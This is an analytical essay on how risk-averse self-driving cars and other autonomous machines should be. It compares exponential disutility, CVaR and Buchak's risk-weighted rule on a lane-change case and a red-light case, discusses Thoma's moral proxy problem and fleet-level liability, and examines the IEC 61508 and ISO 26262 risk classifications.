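Exponential disutility, in the logarithmic form that engineers use, violates A3, A4 and A5. This counts against it when the losses are money, but when they are deaths the axioms may be at fault. A3 is meant to cover only changes of unit, but it also makes a given chance of killing two people exactly twice as bad as the same chance of killing one. Someone averse to accidents with several deaths would deny this. Similarly, two cars might share a software fault that would make both kill someone at the same moment. A5 sets their joint deposit at exactly twice the deposit for one car,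 but a regulator with that aversion would want more. Designers can satisfy this regulator and keep the axioms by charging more than 2*D* for two deaths, but the extra aversion then comes from the costs and not from the risk measure.

Majumdar and Pavone themselves have doubts about A4 and A5 for low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It can't do the tasks of staying upright and watching the target separately, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each would mean.

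### One death or two

In Thoma's lane-change case, staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two. A risk-neutral car changes lanes. The case is a good test of these measures because we can ask how much extra aversion to risk would make the car stay.

Under exponential disutility, staying in lane has an expected disutility of 0.003(e^α − 1). Changing lanes has an expected disutility of 0.001(e^(2α) − 1), which equals 0.001(e^α − 1)(e^α + 1). Staying is therefore better when e^α + 1 > 3, which is equivalent to α > ln 2. The car stays in lane if it treats two deaths as more than three times as bad as one.

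Suppose CVaR uses a tail fraction *q* between 0.1% and 0.3%. If the car stays, one person dies in every case within the tail, so CVaR is one death. If it changes lanes, two people die in part of the tail and nobody dies in the rest, so CVaR is 0.002/*q* deaths. This exceeds one death only if *q* is below 0.2%, so the car changes lanes with any larger tail, including the 5% and 10% tails common in practice.

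Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives staying a cost of 1 − 0.997², or 0.00599 deaths, and changing a cost of 2(1 − 0.999²), or 0.00400 deaths. Both costs are almost exactly double the expected deaths, so their order is unchanged and the car changes lanes. If the two chances keep their ratio of three to one, the rule favours staying, which risks one death rather than two, only once the chance of a fatal outcome exceeds about 86% for staying and 29% for changing.

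The table also shows the effect of each setting in the red-light case, using the federal figures for 2024. One death counts as 1 in the middle columns, and the curve in the exponential rows applies only to the number of deaths. The last column gives the accepted probability for a one-minute wait, in chances per billion.

| Measure | Staying | Changing lanes | Choice | Accepted at the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
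| Expected deaths | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | change | 27 |
| Exponential, α = 0.5 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 | change | 27 |
| Exponential, α = 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0037 | stay | 27 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.060 | 0.040 | change | 1.3 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 2 | stay | 0.027 |
| Buchak, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | change | 13 |

At the light, where only one person can die, a car that uses CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is twenty times as cautious as a risk-neutral car, but in a separate decision it still takes the option that might kill two people. A car that uses an exponential risk measure with α = 1 avoids that option, but at the light it is no more cautious than the risk-neutral car.

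### Why tiny probabilities make such a difference

When each option's probability of causing a death is no larger than the CVaR tail fraction *q*, CVaR multiplies the death cost by 1/*q*, which is 20 for a 5% tail. This gives the risk of death more weight against a sure cost, such as a minute's wait, but doesn't change the ranking of two risky options, because it multiplies both death costs by the same factor.

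Smooth probability weighting has the same effect. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) rewrites Buchak's rule so that each outcome has its own weight. A worst outcome with probability *p* then has a weight of 1 − *r*(1 − *p*). If *r* is smooth and *p* is tiny, this weight is very nearly *p* times the slope of *r* at 1. The slope is 2 for *r*(*p*) = *p*² and 10 for *r*(*p*) = *p*¹⁰. Averaging several CVaRs works in the same way. For example, an equal average of expected cost and CVaR over the worst 5% multiplies the death cost by 10.5.

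No such multiplier can keep the car in its lane. Positive homogeneity makes the 0.1% chance of killing two people exactly twice as bad as a 0.1% chance of killing one. A measure with this property therefore favours staying only if it gives a 0.3% chance less than twice the weight of a 0.1% chance, and smooth weighting gives it almost exactly three times the weight. Buchak's rule can favour staying if its function is extreme, but *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k* needs *k* to be above about 480. A benefit with a 99% chance would then get less than 1% of its full weight, so reaching the destination would count for almost nothing in the car's decisions.

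Weighting functions that are very steep near zero do change how small risks rank. Markowitz and colleagues use such functions from cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people make decisions. One, by the economist Drazen Prelec, gives a probability *p* the weight exp(−(−ln *p*)^η), with η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.65, the 0.3% chance gets a weight of 4.3% and the 0.1% chance gets 3.0%. Two deaths weighted at 3.0% are worse than one weighted at 4.3%, so the car stays in its lane.

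The same function would make the car useless at the red light, because it would accept only about a 5 in 10³⁶ chance of a death to save a minute, which is effectively a ban. Easwaran goes further and allows infinite weight on the worst outcome. A car with that rule would choose the option with the least bad worst case, however improbable that case was, so it would have the same problem as a car with an infinite death cost.

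The probabilities in the lane-change case are also far higher than those in ordinary driving. If they were a million times smaller, at 3 and 1 in a billion, the threshold for the exponential curve would still be ln 2, but the CVaR tail would have to be narrower than 2 in a billion. A planner that simulates a few thousand futures is very unlikely to sample even one from a tail that narrow. Designers who want a machine to avoid multiple deaths at realistic probabilities should therefore put that aversion into the penalty for deaths, where they can also check what it implies for a bus.

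### Planning ahead with CVaR

CVaR's multiplier also depends on when the machine does the calculation. Suppose a car with a 5% tail plans its trip at home, and there is a 1% chance that it will meet the red light. The delay is then a rare bad outcome that fits inside the tail. CVaR multiplies both the delay and the possible death by 20, so the car plans to go whenever *p* is below *c*/*D*, as a risk-neutral car would. At the light, the delay is certain and CVaR multiplies only the death, so the car goes only if *p* is below a twentieth of *c*/*D*. The threshold changes even though the car has learned only that the light is red, which its plan already allowed for.

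Majumdar and Pavone want to rule out this kind of reversal. Under their condition, time consistency, a plan that is less risky than another in every situation that could arise at the next step must also be less risky now. In their example, a plan judged by CVaR over the worst two-thirds of outcomes is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in both of the situations that could follow. They recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the plan, though they admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

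The multiplier can also become very large. Suppose a cyclist dies only if the sensors miss her and she then fails to swerve. If each event has a chance below 5%, working backwards with a 5% tail multiplies the penalty for a death by 20 at each step, or 400 in all. A third unlikely event, treated as its own step, would raise the multiplier to 8,000. If the software treats the original two events as a single step, the multiplier is only 20. An engineer who splits the plan into finer steps could therefore make the car far more cautious without changing its risk setting.

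### Equal risks and multiple deaths

Under law invariance it doesn't matter who is in danger, so putting all the risk at a crossing on one night watchman is just as bad as spreading it among a thousand people. Many people would prefer to spread it. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) shows that this preference conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. Under one policy, Ann is certain to die. Under the other, Ann and Bob each have an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies, and the second is fairer, but it has a 25% chance of leaving the village with no doctor.

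The general proof takes only a few lines. Let Ann's chance of dying be *m* + *d* and Bob's *m* − *d*, so the expected number of deaths is 2*m* whatever *d* is. If the risks are independent:

- chance that both die = (*m* + *d*)(*m* − *d*) = *m*² − *d*²
- chance that neither dies = (1 − *m* − *d*)(1 − *m* + *d*) = (1 − *m*)² − *d*²

Making the risks more equal means reducing *d*, which raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by the same amount and makes a single death less likely. Anyone who judges policies only by the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must therefore prefer this wider spread of outcomes, which means regarding the second death as adding less harm than the first. Exponential disutility with a positive α makes the second death add more harm, so it always favours putting the risk on one person.

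For a single manoeuvre, the conflict between risk aversion and fairness is tiny. Suppose a car can either leave one cyclist with a 2 in 100 million chance of dying or split that risk equally between two cyclists. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both cyclists die is only 1 in 10 quadrillion. With α at ln 2, splitting the risk raises the total expected disutility by about one part in 200 million, so almost any concern for fairness would outweigh the increase.

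Over a whole population the effect is much larger. If each of a million people has an independent one in a million chance of dying, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to compare risks of this kind with the certain death of one unidentified person. Their results suggest that most people are averse to catastrophes and don't favour equal risks. Later research on attitudes to social risks has found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it, so this result doesn't settle what the public wants.

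Other replies asked what equality should mean. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, worked out which of six possible equity conditions are compatible in a society of two people. A year later, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* separated equality in people's chances from equality in their fates, and combined both with the number of deaths in one utility model. Stefánsson's doctors show why the distinction is necessary. If a coin toss decides which of them dies, they have equal chances but unequal fates. If it decides whether both die or neither does, they are equal in both respects, but the village may lose all its doctors.

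Keeney's proof also depends on the risks being independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, start with two people whose independent chances of dying are 1/2 and 1/4, so that both die with a probability of 1/8. They then give each person a chance of 3/8. The probability that both die rises to 9/64 if the risks stay independent, falls to zero if the two never die together, and rises to 3/8 if they always die together. Bernard and colleagues prove that for two people the conflict remains as long as equalising the risks doesn't make them less correlated. With more people, knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough to tell whether the conflict remains. In one of their examples, three people's risks are uncorrelated in every pair both before and after two of them are made equal, yet the chance that all three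 die falls from 1/8 to zero.

For fleets of machines, correlation between accidents probably matters more than equality of risk. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which would even out the differences between good and bad drivers but might contain a bug that crashed every car on the same day. CVaR over a whole fleet could easily fail to reflect this danger. Suppose one fleet causes an average of 0.01 deaths a day in separate accidents, and another has a 1 in 100,000 daily chance of a shared fault that kills a thousand people. Both have the same expected deaths and a less than 5% chance of any death on a given day, so CVaR over the worst 5% of days is 0.2 deaths for each fleet.

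## Ethics: whose attitude to risk the machine should have

A car's passenger, its manufacturer, the regulator who approves it and a nearby cyclist may all want different amounts of caution. Thoma calls the difficulty of choosing between them the moral proxy problem. A machine that can't be responsible for its own actions acts as a proxy for somebody, but it is often unclear whom. It could be the user, or the kind of person the machine replaces, such as a driver or an ambulance dispatcher. It could also be someone who controls many machines at once, such as a designer or a regulator. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes software agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk from those whose attitudes the developers set or constrain.

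Thoma argues that a machine acting on behalf of a user may be risk averse in a single choice, but one acting on behalf of a designer or regulator should be risk neutral.

### One rescue and a hundred

Engineers usually write an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes such as fast trips, fuel use and accidents, and then program or train the machine to get the highest expected score. This makes the machine risk neutral.

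People often aren't risk-neutral, and Thoma doesn't think they are making a mistake. In one of her examples, a rescue centre must choose between saving one person for certain at one accident and a 50% chance of saving three at another. Thoma lowers the chance to 34% for anyone who finds 50% too good to turn down. The gamble still saves slightly more people on average (1.02), so a risk-neutral centre has to take it, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain. In her lane-change case, a thoughtful driver might accept a 0.3% chance of killing one person at the roadside to rule out a 0.1% chance of killing two people in the other car.

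A designer who programs every rescue centre makes the same choice many times. Thoma supposes that one policy has to cover 100 independent rescues. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the gambles succeed. Thoma puts the chance of this below 0.5%, but it is about 0.04%. Over 100,000 independent lane choices, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average and always changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more people than staying is about 1 in 10,000. Thoma concludes that the cautious policy would be unreasonable in both cases.

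The driver and the designer can disagree without either being inconsistent, because the driver faces one choice and the designer faces 100,000. It is harder to justify a single person refusing one gamble but accepting a hundred, a pattern Thoma compares to a puzzle from the economist Paul Samuelson. Suppose someone follows expected utility theory and would refuse the risky rescue however many people the team had already saved. They would refuse the last of the hundred gambles, so they would prefer 99 gambles and one certain rescue to all hundred gambles. The same reasoning applies to the 99th gamble, and so on back to the first, so they would prefer a hundred certain rescues to the hundred gambles.

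The exponential penalty for deaths has this property. A regulator who applied it to the total deaths in the lane-change case, with α = 1, would choose the policy that kills 300 people on average over the one that kills 200, because the penalty rises so steeply that a tiny chance of a much higher toll outweighs an average saving of 100 lives.

The number of repetitions the argument needs depends on the case. With the 34% gamble, there is still a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the certain policy after a hundred rescues, and it takes more than 33,000 rescues to bring that chance below 0.5%. The probabilities in the lane-change case are also far too high for ordinary driving. If they were 3 and 1 in a billion, 100,000 choices would almost certainly kill nobody under either policy, and it would take 100 billion choices to reach 300 and 200 expected deaths. A million cars that each made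 a hundred such choices a day would make that many in less than three years. A company with fifty delivery drones never would, so its designers face much the same gamble as an individual does, although a national regulator doesn't.

Thoma accepts that the argument also applies to an individual who faces the same risky choice very often. But deaths are too rare for it to apply to a single driver. At average American rates, fifty years of driving cause about one death for every 150 drivers, so hardly anyone drives long enough for their own record to reflect the average rate.

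### Failures that happen together

Thoma assumes that the repeated choices are independent. Cars in a fleet share software, so one mistake can affect all of them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rescue centre's software badly misjudges larger accidents, in which case only 5% of the gambles succeed. Otherwise 55% succeed. Each gamble, taken alone, still has a 50% chance of success (0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 5%). But over 100 rescues, there is now a 10% chance that gambling saves only about 15 people, when the certain policy would have saved 100. Even after a million rescues, the chance that gambling was the worse policy is still 10%.

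The effect can be larger in the lane-change case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a software update makes the cars misjudge traffic behind them, so that one lane change in ten kills two people. If the update is sound, changing lanes is perfectly safe. Overall, each lane change still has a 0.1% chance of killing two people, as in Thoma's version.

| Policy for 100,000 choices | Expected deaths | Typical deaths | Average deaths in the worst 1% of cases |
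|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay, independent risks | 300 | about 300 | about 350 |
| Always change, independent risks | 200 | about 200 | about 255 |
| Always change, possible shared fault | 200 | 0 | 20,000 |

With the shared fault, changing lanes has a 99% chance of being the better policy, but a regulator could reasonably refuse it, so a high chance of doing better is not enough to justify risk neutrality. Thoma's original case is convincing partly because the bad results are mild. When the risks are independent, even the worst 1% of results from changing lanes are better than the average result from staying.

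This doesn't give the car a reason to stay in its lane, though. The fault could just as easily be in the software that watches for pedestrians, and then staying would be the catastrophic policy. Making the car more timid in each choice gives no protection unless its designers know which option the fault affects. They can protect people better by trying an update on a few cars first, or by running different software in different parts of the fleet.

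Thoma's designer also makes all 100,000 choices at once, whereas a real operator can watch what happens. If the operator noticed the fault after 50 crashes and stopped the lane changes, 100 people would have died instead of 20,000. This works only if the crashes are spread over weeks, because nobody could intervene in time if they all happened on the morning of the update.

Designers can therefore accept most of Thoma's argument and still be averse to risk. They should be risk neutral about single manoeuvres and averse to large total numbers of deaths across the fleet.

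### Letting users choose

Thoma doesn't say that the designer's perspective should always take priority, and writes in a shorter piece on the same problem that the right answer isn't obvious and may depend on the context.

The best argument for the user's perspective comes from liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and companies shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, each owner could choose one for their machine. Some philosophers already want cars to have adjustable ethics settings, and Thoma points out that these proposals usually leave out risk aversion and should include it. Users are also closer to the harm than designers. They decide to send the car out, they may see the crash, and they have to live with a choice they might not have made.

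Thoma finds less convincing the claim that a compulsory setting would be paternalistic. Stopping people from harming others isn't normally paternalism, and the claim assumes that the choice belonged to the user. The argument from neutrality has a similar weakness, because leaving the choice to users is neutral among users but not between users and everyone else. In the lane-change case, the car's passenger is safe either way, and all the risk falls on three people who have no access to the setting.

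A natural compromise is to let users make their cars more cautious than some legal minimum. Whether this protects bystanders depends on what the setting changes. Raising the death cost makes the car wait at more red lights, which makes the people around it safer, but raising pure risk aversion may keep the car in its lane and put more lives at risk on average. If cars with higher pure risk aversion made a tenth of the 100,000 lane choices, the expected death toll would rise from 200 to 210. Some cars on sale already offer a choice of driving style, and a regulator who wanted to limit such choices would need to know which quantity each style changes.

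Users might also choose settings that favour themselves. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that everyone could end up with a selfish setting even though they would all prefer everyone to have an altruistic one. Suppose a selfish setting lowers the risk to a car's own passenger by one unit and adds three units to the risk of other road users. Each passenger gains by switching to it, but if they all switch, each is two units worse off. A compulsory setting then serves the users' own interests. It doesn't in the lane-change case, where a risk-averse user gains nothing from other people's cars being risk neutral and loses the choice.

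### Choosing for the people at risk

Since bystanders bear much of the risk, perhaps their attitudes to risk should count instead of the user's, but the car has no information about those attitudes. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) sets out three positions on how to choose for someone else: we are free to use any reasonable attitude, including our own; we have to use a particular one, whatever the other person thinks; or we have to defer to that person's attitude.

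Buchak argued in 2017 that when we choose for someone else, we should follow their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. In her example, an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice does nothing for a spasm and helps a pulled muscle a little. You might reasonably try heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice, unless the chance of a pulled muscle were very small. Your acquaintance could reasonably blame you for taking a risk they would have refused, but not for being too careful.

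Thoma replies that this difference needs a justification, since an overcautious choice can also leave someone worse off. People also don't reliably behave as Buchak recommends. Thoma cites a review of experiments in which people were sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less.

When a machine chooses for many people, deferring to each person's attitude to risk can shorten their lives overall. Thoma compares a treatment that takes two years off a patient's life for certain with one that has a 10% chance of taking off 18 years. The risky treatment takes off 1.8 years on average, but a patient may reasonably prefer the certain loss. If software makes this choice for 10,000 independent patients who all prefer the certain loss, deferring to them loses 20,000 years of life. Overriding their preference and choosing the risky treatment for everyone would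 lose about 18,000 years, with only about a 0.01% chance of losing more than 20,000.

There is a good case for medical software respecting patients' wishes, because each patient bears the risk of their own treatment. A car puts different people at risk depending on what it does. The person at the roadside is safest if the car changes lanes, and the two people in the other car are safest if it stays in its lane. Instructing the car to be cautious on behalf of others doesn't settle which of them it should protect.

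One way to settle it is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone affected, and Buchak adopts the same assumption. Consider someone who has an equal chance of being any of the three people in the lane-change case:

- chance of dying if the car stays = 1/3 × 0.3% = 0.1%
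- chance of dying if the car changes lanes = 2/3 × 0.1% = 0.067%

This person can only live or die, so if they want to live, they prefer the lower chance of death, however risk averse they are. The rescue case works the same way. Someone who might be any of the four people waiting for help has a 25% chance of being saved under the certain policy and a 37.5% chance under the gamble. Even if the gamble succeeds only 34% of the time, their chance is 25.5%, still better than the certain policy's 25%.

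This is a strong reason not to program pure risk aversion about numbers of deaths into such choices, and it holds even if the choice is made only once. The wish to rule out two deaths comes from the person making the decision, or from others who care about the total, not from anyone's attitude to their own survival. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends such feelings and thinks a decision-maker may refuse to risk a very bad outcome happening "on my watch". That seems fair for a driver who will remember the crash for life. But if a manufacturer applied the same attitude to 100,000 lane choices, it would spare itself some discomfort and about 100 more people would die.

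The calculation leaves out harms that depend on who dies together, such as a village losing both its doctors. The assumption of equal chances is also controversial, and Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that Buchak isn't entitled to it. The assumption is less artificial than usual for road users, who often change roles. The lane-change calculation doesn't need Buchak's larger theory, which uses the veil to argue for giving extra weight to people who are worse off. Jacob Nebel objects to that theory in *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance*, where he shows that her method can recommend choices that everyone affected would reject, and choices that are certain to lead to worse distributions.

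At the red light, attitudes to risk do matter, because losing a minute is a third possible outcome. Under Buchak's default, designers should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. But nobody has established whether that is *r*(*p*) = *p*², which halves the probability of death the machine accepts, or *r*(*p*) = *p*¹⁰, which cuts it to a tenth.

### Imposing a risk on someone

The cyclist at the light knows she is the cyclist, so she isn't behind a veil of ignorance. She may also never ride in a self-driving car. Contractualists, who hold that moral rules must be justifiable to each person, think these facts matter. They disagree about whether the rule has to be justifiable before anyone knows who will be hurt, or to the people who actually are hurt.

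In the earlier example, a million cars each go through one red light a day and together kill about ten people a year. Suppose they serve a region of ten million people. Each daily passenger saves about six hours a year. If the rule has to be justifiable to the ten people who die, it fails, because nobody else gains anything comparable to a life. But this standard would also rule out nearly all ordinary driving, which kills people for the sake of other people's convenience.

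If the rule only has to be justifiable beforehand, each resident can complain of an extra risk of death of about 1 in a million a year. A daily passenger gets six hours in return, which are worth more than the risk at federal values. A child who never rides gets nothing and has a reason to object. Paying every resident about $13 a year would cover the risk at the federal value of a statistical life, but it would not mean that they had consented to it.

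The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed judging a risk by the whole practice it belongs to. He thinks people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. The child might be safer among self-driving cars that sometimes go through red lights than among human drivers, but she would be safer still if the same cars always waited. Whether the system works to her advantage depends on whether we compare it with human drivers or with cars that always wait, and a manufacturer will prefer the comparison with human drivers.

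Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, looks for a justification that the affected person can accept however the gamble turns out. She argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a riskier option for someone else even when it doesn't have the highest expected utility, and that this is easier to justify when every option is bad. That could apply to a car carrying a passenger who is bleeding to death, if the risk falls on the passenger. But if the car takes a risk to save a minute and kills the cyclist, it is hard to think of a justification the cyclist could accept.

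Comparing people's complaints one at a time can also favour an option with far more expected deaths. In the lane-change case, the person at the roadside faces the largest individual risk and so has the strongest complaint, so the car should change lanes. If the other car were a bus carrying 40 people, who would all die in a crash, each of them would still face only a 0.1% risk. The comparison would still favour changing lanes, even though the expected deaths would be 0.04 for changing and 0.003 for staying. Designers need a way to add up risks to different people, and can use individual complaints only to limit how unfairly the total is shared.

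Fairness may also depend on who created the danger. Kauppinen notes in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that designers can program principles for distributing risk in advance, whereas previously people could only judge a driver's decision afterwards. Germany's ethical guidelines for automated driving give special protection to people who are not "involved in the generation of mobility risks". The Petrie-Flom Center asks whether passengers are always involved in this sense, in which case the rule could require a car to sacrifice them. The distinction is easier to apply at a red light, because the passenger gains the minute and the cyclist had no part in the decision.

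Letting each bystander set the limit would not work, because the most cautious person in a city would then decide for everyone. Thoma describes a proposal by the philosopher Tobey Scharding to treat a public risk as justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it. This would give designers a usable figure, but people more cautious than average would still be exposed to risks they reject.

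### Who answers for the deaths

Thoma thinks the moral proxy problem makes it harder to defend the common view that designers and users share responsibility for what a machine does. It seems unfair to blame the designers for the total if the cars follow their users' cautious attitudes and 300 people die instead of 200. If the cars are risk neutral, it also seems unfair to blame one user for a choice that makes sense only across the whole fleet. Luck is another reason not to blame individual users. Two people may use identical cars in the same way, but only one of the cars ever encounters someone stumbling at the roadside.

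Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a legal answer from Keiichi Ito of the US Attorney's Office. Ito starts from the German doctrine of permitted risk, under which society tolerates the danger of motor vehicles because it benefits from them. When an accident happens, however, the law puts the burden almost entirely on the individual driver. Ito argues that this arrangement becomes untenable once software replaces the driver's judgement, and that liability should move to the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology. Ito also proposes that manufacturers pay into a fund modelled on compensation for nuclear damage.

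This fits Thoma's argument, since the authority that approves a fleet is the one that faces the repeated choice. The details of the fund would also affect how much risk manufacturers accept. The deaths caused by the million cars that each go through one red light a day would be valued at about $130 per car per year, the same as the time their passengers save. A manufacturer that paid the full amount for every death would have no financial reason to accept a higher probability of death. If it paid only a tenth as much, it could profit from accepting up to ten times the probability. If every manufacturer paid the same flat fee however many people its cars killed, the fund would compensate families without giving manufacturers a reason to make the software safer.

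Ito would treat these accidents as legally justified. A court could apply that idea only if it knew how much risk the authority had permitted, so the authority would have to specify a numerical level of risk or approve one chosen by the manufacturer.

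## Risk matrices and the attitudes built into them

Safety engineers tend to use a risk matrix and rarely write down a cost for a death. The matrix gives each combination of frequency and harm a class, such as tolerable or unacceptable. The best-known example comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems. In *Stop at red?*, Lopez-Miguel (2023) uses this matrix to work out how risk averse a self-driving car should be at a red light.

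### The IEC 61508 matrix

Lopez-Miguel gives the matrix with these frequencies:

| Frequency | Minor injuries | Major injuries | One death | Several deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: above 1 in 1,000 | undesirable | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Probable: down to 1 in 10,000 | tolerable | undesirable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Occasional: down to 1 in 100,000 | tolerable | tolerable | undesirable | unacceptable |
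| Remote: down to 1 in a million | acceptable | tolerable | tolerable | undesirable |
| Improbable: down to 1 in 10 million | acceptable | acceptable | tolerable | tolerable |
| Incredible: below that | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

Under IEC (1997), a draft of the standard, even a "tolerable" risk must be reduced unless doing so would cost more than the improvement is worth. An "undesirable" risk must be reduced unless doing so is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. The matrix therefore combines two of the settings from the red-light example. The border of the unacceptable class is a risk limit, and below it engineers still need a death cost to compare the cost of reducing a risk with the deaths this would prevent.

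The numbers in the first column are illustrative. The rows in the 1997 draft have names but no frequencies, though the draft suggests that "frequent" could mean more than ten times a year. A note calls the table an example, not "a specification for future use". The published second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), still calls the table an example and doesn't require any particular method. The same is true of the draft third edition (2025) from CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards. IEC's project page for that edition (2026) shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026 and lists only updated references and alignment with the rest of the standard as major changes.

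Lopez-Miguel gives no unit for the frequencies. Other versions of the table give the same numbers as failures per year, so "frequent" starts at one failure per thousand years. That is 10,000 times rarer than the draft's suggestion of ten times a year, so two engineers could both say they were using the IEC matrix and accept very different risks.

Under the 1997 draft, regulators, the people who create a risk and the people exposed to it are meant to agree on the numbers for each industry. The draft defines tolerable risk as risk that is accepted based on "the current values of society". RVS, a German research group on computer safety, objects that this definition doesn't specify who accepts the risk or how to find out what those values are.

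Once engineers have chosen the numbers, they can work out how reliable a safety system has to be. Suppose a warehouse robot with no emergency stop would kill one worker every 500 years on average. The tolerable limit is one death every 100,000 years, so the emergency stop can fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. This requires safety integrity level 2, on a scale from 1 to 4. If the robot could kill several workers at once, the limit would be one such accident every million years. The emergency stop could then fail at most once in every 2,000 times and would need level 3.

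The standard also caps the reliability that engineers can claim. For a single safety system that runs continuously, the cap is one dangerous failure per billion hours, or about one in 114,000 years. If every such failure killed someone, the hazard would be in the "remote" row, and moving it to either of the two rows below would require some other protection.

### One death or several

A hazard that kills one person becomes unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, and one that kills several people becomes unacceptable above 1 in 100,000. The border between tolerable and undesirable is also ten times lower for several deaths. At these borders, an accident with several deaths therefore counts as ten times as bad as one with a single death.

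The matrix treats several deaths as ten times as bad as one. If "several" means two, this is a strong aversion to multiple deaths. An exponential penalty would need an α of about 2.2 to match it, while an α of 0.7 is enough to keep the car in its lane in Thoma's lane-change case. But "several" could also mean 40, and then each of the 40 people counts for a quarter as much as someone who dies alone. The extra aversion also disappears at the bottom of the table, where accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill several both become acceptable at 1 in 10 million.

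In the lane-change case, the choice under a risk matrix can depend heavily on the exact probabilities. Suppose they were fifty times smaller than Thoma's and applied to a whole year. Staying in lane would then carry a 6 in 100,000 chance of killing one person, which the matrix classes as undesirable. Changing lanes would carry a 2 in 100,000 chance of killing two, which it classes as unacceptable. An engineer who followed the matrix would keep the car in its lane, although this causes 50% more expected deaths. With Thoma's original probabilities, both options are unacceptable. If the chances were 3 in a billion for staying and 1 in a billion for changing, both would be acceptable. In either case, the matrix gives no reason to prefer one option.

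The CENELEC draft describes a graph with a sloping line that sets a maximum frequency for accidents with a given number of deaths or more. This avoids treating two deaths and 40 deaths alike. The slope depends on how averse an organisation is to large accidents, so whoever draws the line has to choose that level of aversion openly.

### Integrity levels for cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers list the ways an electronic system could malfunction and the situations in which this would be dangerous, and give each combination three grades. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the scales:

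- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure**, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible for the driver to control).

Together, the three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the least demanding requirements to D for the most demanding. If no grade is zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding the grades. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. A steering failure at speed can kill people (3), cars are often driven at speed (4), and the driver can do little about the failure (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* also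 gives steering as an example of level D.

Unlike the IEC matrix, ISO 26262 has no separate grade for several deaths. A fault that kills one cyclist and a fault that kills 40 bus passengers both get S3, so the severity grade gives no extra weight to large accidents.

The controllability grade causes trouble when there is no driver. A potentially fatal fault in a common situation scores 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If almost any driver could correct it, it scores 1 for controllability, which gives level B. In a driverless car, the same fault could score 3 for controllability and need level D, unless other people on the road could avoid the harm.

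The levels also don't show how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out that ISO 26262 gives no explicit criteria for accepting risk and doesn't quantify how much its measures reduce risk. For driver-assistance systems, engineers could use a human driver's ability to take over as a reference. Salem and colleagues find no agreed level of reasonable risk for automated driving systems, and European rules require manufacturers to define their own criteria.

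The scope of the standard matters even more for the red-light example. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. If a car runs a red light and kills a cyclist because its designers set a low death cost, nothing has malfunctioned. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers weaknesses in a system's intended behavior, but Salem and colleagues note that it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. A car could therefore meet ISO 26262's strictest requirements for steering reliability and still accept a high probability of death at red lights.

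### Smaller risks with worse ratings

A matrix can give a smaller risk a worse rating than a larger one. The IEC example rates a hazard as undesirable if it has a 1.1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing one person. It rates a hazard as tolerable if it has a 9 in 10 million chance per year of killing 100 people, although this second hazard causes about eight times as many expected deaths. Aversion to catastrophes can't justify these ratings, because it is a reason to rate the second hazard even worse.

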